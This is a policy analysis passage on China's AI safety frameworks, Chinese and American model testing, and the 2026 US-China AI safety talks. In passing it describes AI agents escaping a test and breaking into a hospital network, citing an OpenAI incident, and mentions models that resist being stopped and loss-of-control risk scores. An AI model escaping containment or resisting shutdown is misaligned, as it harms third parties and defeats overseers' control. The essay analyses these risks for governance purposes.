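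American testing is also less independent than its volume suggests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, had already described external reviews across the industry as far from independent.

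The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote for developers in July 2025 is much closer to a Western company's safety policy than Framework 2.0. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds for intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Research institutes and non-profits also do much of the published testing in China.

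This is a stopping rule, which 2.0 lacks, though it is just as voluntary as 2.0. The laboratory tested recent models against the lines in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and found that none had crossed a red one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in February. According to Concordia AI, a state-affiliated think tank has also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

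Concordia also runs a platform that compares models from both countries. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early set of results, found consistently low risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For cyberattacks, the risk from the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined. Across all models, the highest recorded risk score rose within a year by 50% for loss of control and 38% for biology. These results fit Sheehan's account, but they are indirect evidence because they measure how risky the models are rather than how much their developers test them.

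The newer results are less reassuring. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the jump.

Some Chinese developers have started to do more. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai was one of two companies that had shared more about their risk assessments by December 2025, though no Chinese company made the top three in its index. In September 2026 Concordia noted a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and in October it reported that Kimi was curbing cyberattack abilities and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Sheehan's description probably still holds, though less well than it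 did in May.

### From guidance to standards

The history of version 1.0 gives some support to Sheehan and Singer's expectation that China will quickly turn guidance into binding standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 was released, TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that mapped the existing and future standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* found that technical standards plans from early 2025 included frontier risks. But the standards TC260 finished were on labelling, which was already a political priority.

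Two documents from late 2025 are probably not products of 2.0, though they look like it. One is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April, five months before 2.0 appeared. As its title suggests, it concerns companies that offer AI services.

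TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies came out a week after Framework 2.0. Under them, service providers should report significant incidents to regulators, and suspending the service is listed as one way to contain an incident. Such a suspension comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a Western company's capability threshold is meant to keep a dangerous model from being released. The guidelines barely cover frontier risks, but Concordia AI thought the reporting channels and response teams could later be used for more serious dangers.

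The risk-grading standard, for which TC260 sought drafters after the release, is a better test of 2.0's influence. It is unclear what became of the standard, and the analysts who noted the call for drafters have not reported a finished version. When TC260 released version 3.0 a year later, it again put general grading principles in an appendix. Even a finished standard might do little about dangerous models, since its title, which SESEC gives as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", refers to applications.

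The committee's new working group on AI safety may matter more. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the laboratory that helped write the red lines, and he could propose something similar as a national standard. That standard would give developers an official threshold for suspending work on a model. However, a recommended standard would bind them only if regulators made it part of a compulsory assessment that also covered open-weight models.

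## What does it mean for US-China talks on AI safety?

Whether Framework 2.0 helps predict China's behaviour in negotiations depends partly on whom the drafters were writing for. Its warnings about catastrophe are more likely to be sincere, and to lead to standards, if the drafters were mainly addressing Chinese officials. If they mainly wanted to impress foreign governments, the document is AI diplomacy and the warnings may not be sincere.

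### A foreign or a domestic audience?

Sheehan and Singer find some evidence that the framework addresses a foreign audience. Framework 2.0 says that version 1.0 was meant to promote consensus among governments and to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international cooperation that Xi Jinping announced in 2023. Both versions came with an official English translation. A few passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats.

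Sheehan and Singer conclude, however, that the framework is mainly domestic. Version 1.0 led to Chinese standards, and the CAC released 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event. At the UN a week later, China instead presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which they describe as a relatively vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China does. They think the framework lets China lead by example abroad but doesn't lay the groundwork for any specific agreement.

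This seems right, although the finished standards are weak evidence for it because they were about labelling. The content of 2.0 is better evidence, since the drafters ask each sector's regulators to adapt the risk grading to their own field, which is of little use to a foreign diplomat. The translation is a poor guide to the intended audience because translating a document costs almost nothing.

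A document written for domestic use is better evidence of what Chinese experts think than one written for foreign readers, because ministries that based their standards on a document written for show would end up with bad standards. But the framework is a poor basis for a treaty. TC260 writes technical standards and cannot commit China to anything abroad. The framework isn't binding even within China, and it has no capability thresholds that another government could check.

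American negotiators could still use Framework 2.0 to ask better questions. For example, Framework 2.0 recommends circuit breakers for "extreme situations". An American official could ask which Chinese developers have installed one and whether anyone has tried it on a model that resists being stopped, and would learn something even from a vague answer.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, six days before American and Chinese officials met in New York to discuss AI. The timing is probably a coincidence, since versions 1.0 and 2.0 also came out in September. Version 3.0's call to study norms that everyone could accept might interest foreign governments, but its entry counting export controls as an AI safety risk would make it an awkward agenda for talks with the United States.

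### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Julian Gewirtz, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Beijing had at first given the idea "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. It agreed after concluding that talking had little downside.

Later in 2024 the two governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped, and Donald Trump and Xi did not restart them when they met in South Korea in October 2025. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI says the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between the Geneva meeting and May 2026. Gewirtz recalls that senior officials in the new Trump administration openly mocked AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos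 model changed their attitude, because it showed that dangerous capabilities already existed.

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

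Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to happen. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the officials left chip export controls out of the AI talks. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

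After Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs and called the Chinese statement "light on details" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

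In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report adds that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

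The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military AI.

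Chinese readouts are selective, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways in one interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version would let a general order an attack and leave an AI system to choose the targets, while the first would require a person to take part in that choice too. Without an agreed text, outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted either.

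As of early December 2026, the next meeting is due mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether the separate round of AI talks planned for November took place. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions it.

### Who connects the framework to the talks?

Few analysts connect Framework 2.0 to US-China talks on AI safety. Just as the Beijing summit was starting, Sheehan cited it on ChinaTalk as evidence that safety had risen on the Chinese government's agenda. He did not propose that the two countries negotiate over its text, and he added that officials had reportedly not yet made up their minds.

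Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published around the same summit, goes a little further. It cites updated guidance from a Chinese technical committee, apparently Framework 2.0, as a sign that China "might be ready for these discussions". But it takes this point from Sheehan, so it is not a second, independent reading of the framework. It also describes the guidance as a realistic assessment of the vulnerabilities of Chinese models, which is generous, because the framework lists dangers of AI in general and does not report how any Chinese model performed.

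Most of the debate about the talks doesn't refer to the framework. Sheehan doesn't cite it in his fullest proposal for the talks, published in July, and neither do the Chinese experts whose views Concordia AI summarised in May. One of their essays, from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cites the International AI Safety Report and Mythos as evidence.

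Framework 2.0 is mainly a domestic document. Its most direct use in the talks would be to clarify terms, since the two governments don't yet use the same word for the technology. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks. The framework's two meanings of "loss of control" would be a good place to start.

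### What the two sides could do

Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that he had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each country holds back if the other does, or of a hotline that both would use as soon as something went wrong. Four months later the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, so he was probably too pessimistic about getting an announcement, but it is harder to say whether anybody will use the channel.

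Xiao warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers. A quick call from Washington that named the company and explained the fault might keep them from mistaking it for a deliberate attack.

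But an American spy agency caught in the same network would have good reason to give the same explanation, so Chinese officials would want technical evidence, which the company might not want to share. The call also depends on the company promptly telling its own government. In China, TC260's emergency guidelines already call for such reports.

Sheehan would focus on working-level talks about how to test models for dangerous abilities. Chinese developers do much less of this testing than American ones, and he thinks their models are capable enough for that to matter to Americans. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, likewise argued that if Chinese laboratories are nine months behind, one of them will have a model comparable to Mythos in nine months, and criminals anywhere might exploit it.

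Sharing testing methods is risky because learning to test for an ability can help a developer build it. For example, American experts could safely advise a Chinese laboratory to check whether its model helps novices make pathogens. Handing over the test questions with expert answers would be riskier, since the laboratory could train a model on them. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a July essay for Carnegie, suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, but the comparison can help rule out bad exchanges. Where the details are too sensitive, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss only their broad approach to testing.

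Sheehan calls the wider strategy "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better and let each see what the other is doing, so that neither assumes its rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the strategy doesn't depend on them. Sheehan also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers models, labels generated content and regulates companion chatbots, without copying its censorship.

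This approach should work for precautions that are worth taking for their domestic benefits alone. China has good reason to stop a Chinese model from helping criminals attack Chinese banks, even if America does nothing. The approach works less well for a precaution whose main drawback is falling behind, such as delaying a powerful model for several months, because each government would want the other to delay as well. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

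Bessent's November plan to exchange testing practices is close to what Sheehan had asked for. Xiao also wants technical exchanges on safety evaluation, as well as joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Like Sheehan, she considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in MeriTalk, argues that such practical steps do not require "broad trust". Some former American officials see a more selfish benefit. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they say the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

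Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, wants to build on the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons by extending it to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the US and China would have to agree on which uses to ban. That would be harder than agreeing that humans should stay in control, but also more useful.

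### Chips, trust and open models

Export controls are the most obvious obstacle. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts told CNA that the new restrictions could strain the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

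Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a trade of Chinese safety work for chips. He argues that safety work done as a grudging concession wouldn't succeed, and that the Americans should walk away if such a trade is all Chinese officials want. He is probably right about the quality of such work. But leaving chips out removes what Beijing most obviously wants from Washington on AI, so the talks will have to be worth having for their own sake. Gewirtz's account of 2024 suggests that Beijing may accept this, at least while talking requires it to give up little.

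Verification is also a problem. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously" and test for it, Americans can't take their word for it. He thinks a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, though it doesn't guarantee that they will act. This is a sensible standard for exchanging advice, but it wouldn't be enough for a promise to stop training a dangerous model, because officials could understand the danger and continue in secret.

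Both governments also tend to see the other country as the source of danger, which leaves little room for a joint slowdown. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, while the commentator on the *Qiushi* website had blamed the Hugging Face break-in on America's market-led approach.

Chinese experts also object to letting Washington set the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and model-testing methods, but she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Her objection would apply to an American proposal that Chinese developers adopt thresholds modelled on those of OpenAI or Anthropic. A proposal that started from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines might meet less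 resistance, even if the resulting thresholds were much the same.

Open-weight models may be the hardest subject. Bessent said in May that he aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model. The strongest open models are Chinese, and Beijing is using them to build goodwill abroad, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Cai warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. The American side could cite the warning about criminals and open models in Framework 2.0, and the Chinese side could cite the criticism of closed models in version 3.0. Both citations would be accurate, but the two sides would still have to decide whether any model is too dangerous to release openly.
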